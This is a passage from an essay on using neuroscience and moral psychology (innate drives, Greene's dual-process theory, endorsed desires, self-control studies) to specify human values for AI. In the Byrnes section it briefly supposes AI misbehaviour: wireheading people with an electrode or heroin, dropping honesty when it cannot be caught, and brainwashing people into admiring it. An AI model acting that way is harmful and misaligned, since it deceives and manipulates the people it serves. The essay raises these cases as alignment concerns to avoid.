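Sotala identifies values with concepts that people have come to associate with reward and now value for their own sake. A concept in this sense groups situations that lead to similar outcomes. Sotala supports this with the example of an AI that learned to play Atari games, which could represent two quite different-looking screens similarly if they were about equally promising for the player. Sotala suggests that people store the learned value of a concept at least partly as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with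 it.

This definition can include a particular friendship or a love of books. It also gives an AI a reason not to use the electrode. The AI would check its plan against the person's values before acting, and would not rewrite the person's brain if doing so conflicted with those values. But the definition also includes things that people would rather be without. Sotala notes that someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any situation that might lead to an invitation to a zoo. Each new fear is a concept with negative affect, so the AI would record it as a value. Sotala suggests that the AI could predict how a person would resolve conflicts between values, but accepts that the result might depend on the order in which the person considered them.

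Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture an even larger role. In his view, people acquire concepts such as justice mainly by learning to predict what others say and do, much as a language model learns from text. Reward then makes some of these concepts motivating. In rich countries, where most people can easily meet their basic needs, innate rewards often give little guidance, and people fall back on their culture's idea of what they should do. An AI could learn the same concepts from human writing, without a brain scanner. It could also follow the ideals people express, even when their behaviour falls short of them.

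Culture is not always a reliable source of values, though. Millidge points out that good feelings spread between concepts that people often encounter together, and that propaganda exploits this by repeating a slogan alongside things its audience already likes. An AI that learned people's associations would also learn the ones created by propaganda.

### Innate drives as a model for an AI's own motives

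Byrnes puts more weight on what is innate. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of it and learns from scratch, and a small Steering Subsystem, whose fixed circuits supply innate drives and reflexes. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger. Byrnes counts the wish to be liked among the innate drives, so on his account innate rewards still guide even a well-fed person a great deal.

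Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* uses laughter to illustrate Byrnes's explanation of how fixed circuits could reward something as modern as the respect of a fellow scientist. On this account, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in a basically safe situation, such as tickling. Another part of the brain, which Byrnes calls a thought assessor, learns to predict when this circuit will respond. As the child grows up, the assessor learns to recognize more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as jokes and awkward moments. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, but the details of the theory are far from established.

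*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) also gives a good example of why the innate reward function is a poor guide to what someone wants. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would favour the drug, but they act on their learned values, which reject it. Some people go further and change their own rewards. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI that maximized the original reward function would be working against what these people want.

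Byrnes therefore uses innate drives differently. He wants to give a future AI drives of its own, based on those that make people kind and honest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes four social drives:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy.
- Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that friends and people one admires approve of oneself.
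- Schadenfreude Reward makes it pleasant to think that an enemy is suffering.
- Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies.

He would leave out the two that concern enemies. Sympathy Reward alone would also be dangerous, because a powerful AI maximizing people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people, it leads to pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect for what others want.

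Byrnes is unsure whether these motives would survive in an AI with far more power than people. If people are honest partly because they might get caught, an AI that nobody could catch might stop being honest. An AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. But people can take pride in how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash. He also considers adjusting whatever mechanism makes human decency depend on contact with others.

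The proposal does not specify idealized values. Byrnes says he does not know how to give a brain-like AI a single overriding goal as complicated as doing what idealized versions of ourselves would want. The goals he thinks he could install are simpler and more concrete, or concern people's feelings. He tentatively prefers an AI that takes pride in finding and sharing the truth, and would have that AI work out what to do next.

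These accounts would lead an AI or its designers to collect quite different data. The table applies each account to someone who loves singing in a choir.

| Account | What to measure | What this might reveal about the singer |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin's reward function | Which stimuli the brain treats as rewarding before learning | Company and progress in learning are rewarding |
| Sarma and Hay | Emotional systems shared by mammals, then the person's behaviour | Play and bonding matter, and the singer seldom misses a rehearsal |
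| Sotala | The person's sources of reward, and the affect attached to their concepts | The idea of the choir itself has strong positive affect |
| Millidge | Concepts in language and culture, and the value people attach to them | The singer associates choirs with beauty and community |
| Byrnes | Innate social circuits, and how learning builds on them | The approval of other singers helped turn singing into a source of pride |

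### Inferring the brain's loss functions

Several of these approaches require a much better description of innate rewards than neuroscientists have. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for scientists and funders, examines how researchers might obtain one. It treats rewards as part of a larger set of loss functions. A loss function measures how badly a learning system is doing, and training adjusts the system to minimize it.

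One method is to train artificial neural networks on different tasks and test which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. If one network predicts them clearly better than the others, its loss function may resemble one that the brain uses. So far the method has not distinguished well between candidates. In one study of people listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well, although the listeners spoke only English and could not have been translating German. Scores on nine vision benchmarks had also barely changed in six years.

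Another method works backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal a prediction error *δ*, as the standard theory holds, then

*r* = *δ* + *V*(current) − *V*(next)

where *r* is the reward and the two *V*s are the learned values of the current step and the next one. Suppose that *δ* is 2 and the current step has a value of 5. If the next step has a value of 3, the reward was 4. If the next step has a value of 6, the reward was only 1. The same dopamine signal therefore fits many reward functions, and the researcher needs an independent measure of the learned values to choose between them. The method also depends on the disputed theory of what dopamine signals.

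Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It has a similar problem, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the one inferred depends on how rational the researcher assumes the person to be. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining the method with brain data, which few researchers had tried. They also recommend comparing species to identify drives that evolved long ago.

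The brain's reward function combines several drives and is probably not a fixed formula. Some drives are easier to satisfy than others. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but food never entirely stops being rewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame this continuing reward for part of the rise in obesity. Rewards also change over a lifetime. Mineault and colleagues list affection, social recognition and parental care among the poorly understood rewards, and these are probably the most important for specifying human values.

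Later work has begun to fill this gap. A study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, described in Asterisk, identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus involved in something like loneliness, an unpleasant state that makes isolated mice seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies help explain where particular drives come from, but not how much company is worth to a mouse compared with food. Researchers still know little about how the brain balances competing rewards, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that both neuroscience and AI have neglected what reward functions contain. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning gives the subject a few paragraphs.

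Mineault and colleagues warn against copying human loss functions exactly, even if scientists can infer them. They would screen out drives that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. They add that an AI may need different values from ours, because humans and AI systems competing for the same role could come into conflict.

Screening is not simple, because some drives have both good and bad effects. Byrnes attributes both pride in one's virtues and the pursuit of status to Approval Reward, so a designer could not keep one and remove the other just by switching the drive on or off. The designer would have to decide how strong the drive should be and whose approval should count. Those decisions require an idea of good character, which the designer would have to get from values learned in the ordinary way.

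## Dual-process findings on moral judgment

Innate drives may help explain why people care about one another, but not how someone decides that a particular act is wrong. Psychologists have studied that decision more directly, mostly by asking people about imaginary emergencies in which saving several lives requires killing one person. The best-known explanation of their answers is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which traces moral judgments to two sources that can conflict. If the theory is right, an AI that extrapolated people's moral judgments would need to identify the source of each judgment.

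### The switch and the footbridge

Greene's theory began with two trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, most people approve of turning the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, most people say you should not push a large stranger off a bridge, even though his body would stop the trolley and save the five.

Each action kills one person and saves five, so philosophers have looked for a principle that separates the two actions. The rule against using a person as a means seems to work, because the person on the side track happens to be in the way. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, cite a counterexample in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley uses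 that person as a means too, but most people still approve.

Greene's group instead explained the refusal to push by the emotion that the thought of pushing arouses. Greene later proposed more generally that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as refusing to kill one person to save several, while controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian judgments, such as approving of the killing. Deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and utilitarianism judges acts by how much they benefit everyone overall. The judgments are only "characteristically" deontological or utilitarian because people can make either kind without believing in a moral theory. Greene has also used the dual-process theory to argue for utilitarianism, but the 2001 paper describes its conclusion as "descriptive rather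 than prescriptive".

The theory is hard to test because researchers can observe which dilemma people read and what they answered, but not the process in between.

### What the first scans compared

In each of two experiments, Greene's group scanned nine undergraduates while they judged whether the proposed actions in 60 dilemmas were appropriate. Some dilemmas, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had no moral content. The researchers classified a moral dilemma as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. By this test, pushing the stranger is personal and hitting the switch is impersonal.

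In both experiments, personal dilemmas produced more activity in emotion areas and less in parietal areas associated with working memory than impersonal ones did. A frontal area associated with working memory was also less active in the first experiment, but not in the second. Klein objects that these areas have many functions. A separate problem is that the experiments compared types of dilemma, not the answers people gave. They show that reading about pushing and reading about switching affect the brain differently, whatever the reader decides. The impersonal group also included a dilemma about keeping the money from a lost wallet, so the two groups differed in more than how the killing happens.

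The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. Greene's group expected people to answer slowly when they approved of a personal action, because they had to answer against an emotional reaction. A similar conflict slows people down when they have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. As predicted, approvals took longer than refusals in personal dilemmas, and there was no significant difference in the other dilemmas.

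*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis of this result by McGuire and colleagues, who noticed that almost everyone had refused in a few of the personal dilemmas. When they excluded those dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared. Suppose, for example, that people split evenly on ten hard dilemmas and take 6 seconds to give either answer, and that everyone refuses in five easy ones after 3 seconds. The average refusal then takes 4.5 seconds and the average approval takes 6, even though approval is no slower than refusal in any single dilemma.

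Greene largely accepted the reanalysis but replied that the theory does not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. That distinction was a first attempt to identify what arouses emotion, whereas the theory is about what produces each kind of answer.

Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, came closer to testing this by comparing different answers from 38 people to the same type of dilemma. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Unless someone smothers the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby. Difficult dilemmas like this one produced more activity than easy ones in the dlPFC and the anterior cingulate, an area associated with conflict between responses. The dlPFC was also more active when people approved of the personal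 violation than when they rejected it.

This is better evidence about process, but it covers only half of the theory. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the researchers did not report extra activity in emotion areas when people refused. One area associated with emotion was in fact more active when people approved than when they refused, and Greene's group acknowledged that this was hard to reconcile with a simple match between utilitarian answers and "cognition". The extra activity in the dlPFC might also have resulted from making an uncomfortable choice rather than caused it.

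### Interfering with reasoning

If controlled reasoning produces utilitarian answers, interfering with it should make those answers slower or less common. Such an experiment can provide evidence of causation, which brain scans alone cannot, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explained. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) asked people to judge dilemmas while digits streamed across the screen, and to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian approvals, but it did not slow refusals or change how often people approved.

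The delay fits the theory if people made up for the distraction by taking longer. The evidence would have been stronger if some had run out of capacity and refused. Quinlan and Cohen review later attempts to find this effect. In a study by Trémolière and Bonnefon, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while they judged. A harder pattern made them less willing to kill one person to save five, but not to kill one to save 500. Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither mental load nor time pressure changed how often they approved. With so many participants, the study would probably have detected any important effect.

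Bago and De Neys (2019) asked participants to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and again after thinking it over. If people initially feel that the killing is wrong and approve of it only after reasoning, most final approvals should begin as refusals. Quinlan and Cohen report that 87.5% of final approvals had been approvals from the start. People approved both times in about 74% of cases, moved from refusal to approval in about 11%, and refused both times in about 10%.

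People therefore do not usually need a second, slower stage to reach a utilitarian answer. The first answer may still have involved some reasoning, since it takes little effort to see that five is more than one.

People who refuse also seem to notice the case for saving more lives. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which they were less confident and found the decision harder when the two moral considerations conflicted than when they agreed. A demanding second task did not weaken this effect. Both considerations may therefore come to mind quickly, and people then have to decide between them.

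### Patients with damage to the vmPFC

Studying patients with brain damage is another way to test whether emotion affects moral judgment or merely accompanies it. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six adults with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain, caused by burst aneurysms or surgery to remove tumours. All six had abnormally weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, and their empathy, embarrassment and guilt were impaired, severely in most cases. Their general intelligence was mostly intact, and earlier research indicated that such patients still know explicit moral rules.

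The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose brain damage lay outside areas thought to be important for emotion. Everyone answered 50 questions about whether they would take a particular action to achieve a particular result.

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | How the vmPFC patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 18 | | No significant difference |
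| Impersonal moral | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Personal, with nearly unanimous refusal | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | They refused every time |
| Personal, with disagreement | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | They approved more often than both other groups |

In the last row, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of approving, a patient would have a chance of about 76%. The patients approved more often in all 13 scenarios.

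This experiment is more informative than the scans because it indicates that the vmPFC helps determine the answer. The type of scenario alone cannot explain the result, since all three groups read the same ones. The patients still refused to abandon the baby, so they had not lost their moral sense in general. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules in favour of helping more people and against harming anyone. Without the usual emotional reaction, they followed the first rule more often when the two conflicted.

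Six patients are a small sample, though, and the vmPFC does more than produce emotions. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that similar patients are unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though rejection leaves them worse off. A lack of emotion alone would predict the opposite. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens social emotions such as guilt and compassion but leaves patients with poor control over frustration. This is plausible, but it means the damage does not simply remove emotion and leave reasoning untouched.

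*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that the patients also tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by the outcome and pay too little attention to what the person meant to do. Some of their apparently utilitarian answers may come from the same difficulty in considering anything beyond the immediate facts.

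The word "utilitarian" may be wrong for many of these answers. Kahane and Shackel gave the scenarios to five professional philosophers, who judged that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between utilitarian and deontological options. The patients were clearly more willing to approve of certain harms, but a person can approve of those harms without wanting to do the most good.

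### Utilitarian or just counterintuitive

Pushing the stranger is the utilitarian choice, but most people also find it counterintuitive. If it takes more effort or activates the dlPFC, either property could be the reason. Kahane and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations by adding dilemmas in which the deontological choice is counterintuitive. For example, most people would lie to prevent harm, and only a minority would make the deontological choice to refuse.

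| | Intuitive | Counterintuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Refusing to push the stranger | Refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm |
| Utilitarian | Telling the lie | Pushing the stranger |

In the experiment Kahane describes in *On the Wrong Track*, researchers first collected quick, unreflective judgments from 18 people and counted a judgment as intuitive if at least 13 of them made it. They then scanned a different group and found that almost all of the differences in brain activity and behaviour that others had found between utilitarian and deontological answers came from how intuitive the answers were. Approving of the push and refusing to lie produced very similar results, although they are opposites in moral theory.

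These findings are compatible with a distinction between automatic and controlled judgment, but not with tying each process to one of the two moral theories. An AI that detected signs of effort in someone's brain could infer at most that the person was resisting an intuition, not whether they were doing so to save more lives or to follow a rule.

Counterintuitive answers do not always come from effort. *Cold or calculating?* reports that people who tended to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers scored higher on both need for cognition, which is a liking for effortful thinking, and psychoticism, which involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity, during these answers, in a part of the cingulate cortex linked to empathic concern and guilt. So while some people may have to overcome their feelings to give these answers, others may have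 little feeling to overcome.

### Whether the labels assume the theory

Quinlan and Cohen make a more basic criticism. Researchers usually label approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological", and then use the labels as evidence of how people reasoned. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this requires three assumptions:

- People use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, and never anything else.
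- Utilitarian reasoning always favours the sacrifice, and deontological reasoning always forbids it.
- Neither kind of reasoning ever goes wrong.

An experiment that uses these assumptions to classify its data cannot also test them. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, and they challenge its supporters to name a result that would contradict it.

The first assumption is the weakest, especially for an AI trying to learn what a particular person cares about. Suppose that 60% of people approve of a sacrifice. If all three assumptions hold, 60% of people reasoned as utilitarians. If utilitarian reasoning leads to approval only 90% of the time, and deontological reasoning leads to it 10% of the time, the share of utilitarian reasoners is 62.5%, because 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6. Occasional mistakes therefore hardly change the estimate. But if 40% of people answered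 for some other reason, such as fear of blame, and half of those approved, only 40% of the whole group reasoned as utilitarians.

Greene's theory seems falsifiable, despite the charge that it isn't. It predicted that mental load would reduce the number of utilitarian answers, and Tinghög and colleagues found no such reduction. A better criticism is that the theory never specified exactly how the two processes compete, so supporters have been able to revise it after each failed prediction.

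Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process theory, which Cohen helped to develop. In this theory, people compare the value they place on each option, and evidence builds up to a threshold, much as in Zhu and colleagues' model. People are less willing to push the stranger than to hit the switch because their bias towards doing nothing is stronger in the pushing case. Quinlan and Cohen say their theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in their experimental data. But calling the reluctance to push a bias does not explain where it comes from, and an emotional reaction is an obvious possibility.

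Labels can also hide how much people's answers depend on the setting. Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five caged mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to redirect it to one mouse in another cage. 16% let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of people who read about the same choice as a hypothetical. Participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. An AI that learned someone's values from hypothetical dilemmas might therefore predict their behaviour poorly.

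### Greene's revision

Greene has since given up part of the theory. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts De Neys's argument that the dilemmas do not create a conflict between a fast process and a slow one. He still holds that distinct processes produce conflicting emotional and rational responses, and says the strongest evidence for this comes from lesion studies.

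Besides the vmPFC patients, Greene could point to people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients approved of utilitarian options significantly less often than other people. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal during the task. Across the two patient groups, stronger emotion went with less willingness to approve of harm, as Greene's theory would predict.

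These studies are strong evidence that emotion plays a part, but a single process could also explain them. Suppose that people weigh the good an action would do against their aversion to it, and approve if the good is greater. Smothering the baby might do 6 units of good and arouse 8 units of aversion, so a typical person refuses. If brain damage halves the aversion to 4, the person approves. Abandoning a baby to avoid looking after it might do only 1 unit of good, so a person with half the usual aversion still refuses. This single comparison of two inputs reproduces the main pattern in Koenigs and colleagues' results.

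Greene might reply that the aversion comes from a process of its own, distinct from the process of counting lives. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a process. Both sides can accept that an emotional input affects some judgments and that damage to certain brain areas changes its strength. The lesion studies support this modest claim well, but they do not show that refusing to push is always emotional or that approving always comes from reasoning.

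### Other kinds of moral judgment

People judge plain wrongdoing, such as killing someone for money, more often than they judge choices between one life and five. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non-Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 fMRI articles to compare dilemmas with moral judgments that involve no dilemma. The dilemma studies had 713 participants, and the non-dilemma studies, which covered good behaviour as well as wrongdoing, had 755.

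Both kinds of task consistently activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex), the TPJ on both sides, and the precuneus (near the midline towards the back of the brain). Dilemmas activated the first two more consistently, while judgments without a dilemma more consistently activated the vmPFC, the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, the right temporal pole and part of the precuneus. Fu and colleagues suggest that dilemmas require people to deal with conflict and think about other minds, while the other judgments rely more on quick evaluation based on feeling.

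The two groups of studies differed in other ways that could produce the same pattern. In the dilemma studies, 28 of 30 comparisons asked what the participant would do or should do, whereas 24 of 32 comparisons in the other group involved judging someone else. Every dilemma was unpleasant, but many of the other scenarios were positive or mixed. When Fu and colleagues looked only at negative scenarios, no area was significantly more active for dilemmas. The control tasks differed too, and the statistical threshold for comparing the two groups was lenient.

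The meta-analysis is also a weak test of Greene's theory. It included too few studies to analyse personal and impersonal dilemmas separately. The main analysis did not find consistent dlPFC activation during dilemmas, although the region did appear in a further analysis of areas that tend to be active together. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because the control task was often a nonmoral dilemma, which also takes reasoning, and subtracting its activity would remove any that the two tasks shared.

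Parkinson and colleagues (2011) scanned 38 people who read stories about harm, dishonesty and disgusting behaviour, and found separate brain networks for the three kinds of wrong. In the data Fu and colleagues extracted, comparing all the moral stories with neutral ones produced only one peak of activity. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* cites the 2011 study as evidence that harm and dishonesty involve different networks, but argues that disgust may affect both kinds of judgment at a later stage. Moral judgments could therefore share some later processing even if separate networks handle the content of the stories.

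Brain activity common to disgust and moral condemnation may have little to do with morality. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, scanned 22 people as they read about physically disgusting things and about moral violations. The overlap in activity came from disgusting details in both sets of stories, not from the violations themselves. A decoder trained on stories like these might detect disgusting content and label it immoral.

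### What a specification could use

These experiments partly explain how moral judgments arise. A refusal to harm someone may depend on an emotional reaction, and blame for an accident may depend on how much attention a person pays to the agent's intentions. An AI could use such facts to predict which judgments would change if a person were calmer, better informed or more attentive.

An AI could also look for differences behind identical answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both say they would push the stranger. Ana is horrified by the idea but cannot accept five deaths, while Ben is not much bothered by killing. If both became more compassionate, Ben might change his mind and Ana might not. An AI that recorded only their answers would attribute the same values to both and extrapolate them the same way. Brain data might help distinguish them, but the existing studies report averages and correlations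 across groups, which may be unreliable for one person. Asking Ana and Ben for their reasons would be a sensible place to start.

The brain has no single moral signal for an AI to read. The medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction contribute to many moral judgments, but they are also active when people think about other minds for nonmoral reasons. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene describes the field as the study of general brain systems rather than distinct moral functions. It examines how these systems, such as those for value, control and imagination, work together on problems that we call moral "for nonneuroscientific reasons". Someone would therefore have to tell an AI which judgments are moral before it could learn how the brain produces them.

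## Self-evaluation, self-control and endorsed desires

People judge their own desires as well as other people's actions. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. Under CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were", so it would have to know which desires a person endorses and which they would rather lose. Activity in the vmPFC tracks how much someone currently values an option, but it could be high for a cigarette whether or not the smoker endorses the desire. Researchers have also studied brain activity while people judge themselves, resist temptation or feel sure of a choice, and the activity in any of these cases might be a better sign of endorsement.

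### Desires about desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of endorsing a desire in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Two addicts may crave a drug equally and both take it, but one hates the craving and the other is content with it. In Frankfurt's view, the addict who hates his craving has sided with his wish to abstain, which makes that wish more truly his own than the craving.

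Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to take it. Endorsing a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, means wanting it to be the one that moves you to act.

People can also wish for desires they don't have. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine Anthony, a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others, and Ryan, who stopped desiring his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still did. An AI that measured only their existing desires to help others or have sex would miss both wishes.

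But second-order desires are still desires, and people may pick them up from advertising or a bullying parent. Moving up another level doesn't settle which desires count. Muehlhauser and Helm's Mary, who wants cake and wishes she didn't, may also wish she would stop worrying about what she eats. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing to one desire decisively, though a fanatic can do that too. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this solution was arbitrary, because it does not explain why desires about desires should have any special authority.

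### Wanting and approving

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argued that neuroscience had made CEV more plausible by showing that the brain encodes preferences in neurons' firing rates. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that he would be "very worried" if this signal were closer to wanting, because CEV should start from something closer to approving. His worry fits the way researchers find value signals. They look for neural activity that matches people's choices, and addicts often choose the drug even if they don't approve of taking it.

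In *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors*, Alexander adds approving to wanting and liking. Approving of something means having thoughts about it that fit the way you see yourself. He gives an example of every combination of the three.

| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Romantic love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for an addict who enjoys it but wishes he weren't addicted |
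| Yes | No | Yes | Disc golf, which Alexander played every day and found infuriating |
| Yes | No | No | Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoys it but feels she has to have it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reading non-fiction, which he enjoys but rarely gets round to |
| No | Yes | No | Heroin, for someone who has never been addicted |
| No | No | Yes | Working in a soup kitchen |
| No | No | No | Torture |

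Alexander thinks approval is only a mild reward, strong enough to control easy actions such as talking but not hard ones such as studying. So people tell their friends they are going to learn Swahili, and then don't. If he is right, an AI that learns from people's behaviour will give too little weight to what they approve of, while an AI that follows typed commands may give it too much. Alexander expected command-following AIs to put approval ahead of people's other motives. It isn't clear that this would be good for someone who approves of soup kitchens but hates working in them, and who has casually asked an AI to make them a better person.

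### Judging oneself

In a common experiment, people in a scanner see words such as "honest" or "lazy" and decide whether each word describes them or, in other trials, someone else. The medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, tends to be more active when they judge themselves. This is weak evidence of endorsement, because people can agree that they are lazy without approving of it. Reverse inference is also a problem. *Task-Evoked Whole-Brain Functional Connectivity Predicts Post-Training Go-Choice Bias After Food Go/No-Go Training* (2026) describes the vmPFC as part of a network that supports both thinking about oneself and working out what things are worth. Extra vmPFC activity could mean that a desire fits someone's idea of who they are, or just that they value the thing they desire.

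AuntMinnie's *fMRI study links brain region to moral inconsistency* (2026) reports an experiment by Hongwen Song and colleagues in which some participants judged dishonesty harshly in others but rated their own similar behaviour more leniently. In these participants, the vmPFC was less active and less strongly connected to other regions involved in decisions. In participants who applied the same standard to themselves, the vmPFC was about as active when they made their own choices as when they passed judgment.

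Such a measure might identify people whose moral standards have little influence on their conduct, but it cannot show whether they endorse those standards. A man who condemns small lies but tells them may sincerely accept the rule and fail to follow it, or he may be repeating a rule he would drop if he thought about it. Consistency doesn't prove endorsement either, since someone may obey a rule, and hold others to it, without ever having questioned it.

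People's moral self-image also depends on what others tell them. Praise for moral behaviour improves it and criticism damages it, according to *Identifying the Shared and Dissociable Neural Bases between Self-Worth and Moral Ambivalence* (2024). The paper associates moral self-evaluation with the TPJ, and so with thinking about other minds. An AI that measured a person's moral self-evaluation after a week of praise might get a different result than it would have the week before.

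Someone may also keep a belief because it is part of their identity. *Challenges to political beliefs might engage brain networks tied to self-reflection* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Polish study of people with strong left-wing views. After reading counterarguments, participants became less confident in factual claims but barely changed their political beliefs, and their brains responded differently to the two kinds of challenge. A response like this might show that a belief matters to someone, but they may be protecting it from reflection rather than endorsing it after reflection.

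### The dieting study

Dieting seems a more promising place to look for endorsement, because a dieter may want cake and still endorse refusing it. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare et al. (2009) scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. For each participant, the researchers then picked a food that the person had rated neutral on both, and asked whether they would rather eat each of the other foods instead. Answers ranged from "strong no" to "strong yes", and participants knew that one of their choices would be carried out.

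A simple model of these choices is

*V* = *aT* + *bH*

where *T* and *H* are a food's taste and health ratings compared with the neutral food, and *a* and *b* are the weights a person gives them. Suppose a chocolate bar scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and *a* is 1. Someone who ignores health has a *b* of 0, so the bar is worth 2 and they eat it. If *b* is 1.5, the bar is worth −1 and they turn it down.

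Hare et al. classified 19 people as self-controllers, who rejected most of the foods they found tasty but unhealthy, and 18 as non-self-controllers, who chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC followed the value of the food, reflecting both health and taste in the self-controllers but only taste in the others. The left dlPFC was more active in self-controllers than in non-self-controllers when they resisted temptation, and in both groups it was more active when people resisted than when they gave in. Its activity did not track the health ratings, so it did not seem to be calculating a rival value. Hare et al. concluded that the dlPFC changes the value signal in the vmPFC, which in the model would mean increasing *b*. They found no direct link between the two regions during the task, only an indirect one through another part of the frontal lobe.

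If this account were right, dlPFC activity might show when someone was using a long-term goal to regulate their appetites. Such regulation would be fairly close to Frankfurt's idea of siding with one desire against another.

### Later challenges

In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers used a looser one, which 15 met.

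| Prediction | Hare et al. | Scholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity follows the value of the food | Yes | Yes |
| vmPFC activity reflects health only in self-controllers | Yes, but without a direct comparison of the groups | Same pattern, but no significant difference between the groups |
| The dlPFC is more active when self-control succeeds | Yes | No |
| Activity in the dlPFC and vmPFC is connected during self-control | Only indirectly | Mixed evidence |

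The third result depended on the method of analysis. Hare et al. had taken the small cube in each person's dlPFC that showed the strongest effect. When Scholz and colleagues did the same, they also found more activity during successful self-control. But they found it in white matter too, which consists mainly of connections between neurons and should have shown no difference. Choosing the strongest of many noisy measurements makes a positive result very likely. If 100 independent measurements contain only random noise, the highest will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. When Scholz and colleagues averaged activity across the whole dlPFC region, the effect disappeared.

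With only 15 self-controllers, the researchers could have missed a weak effect. But the differences they did find in the dlPFC were in the opposite direction, with less activity in self-controllers. Scholz and colleagues suggest that these people may find tempting food less valuable to begin with. If so, effort would be an unreliable sign of endorsement, because people who fully endorse their diets may have formed habits that make tempting food easy to refuse.

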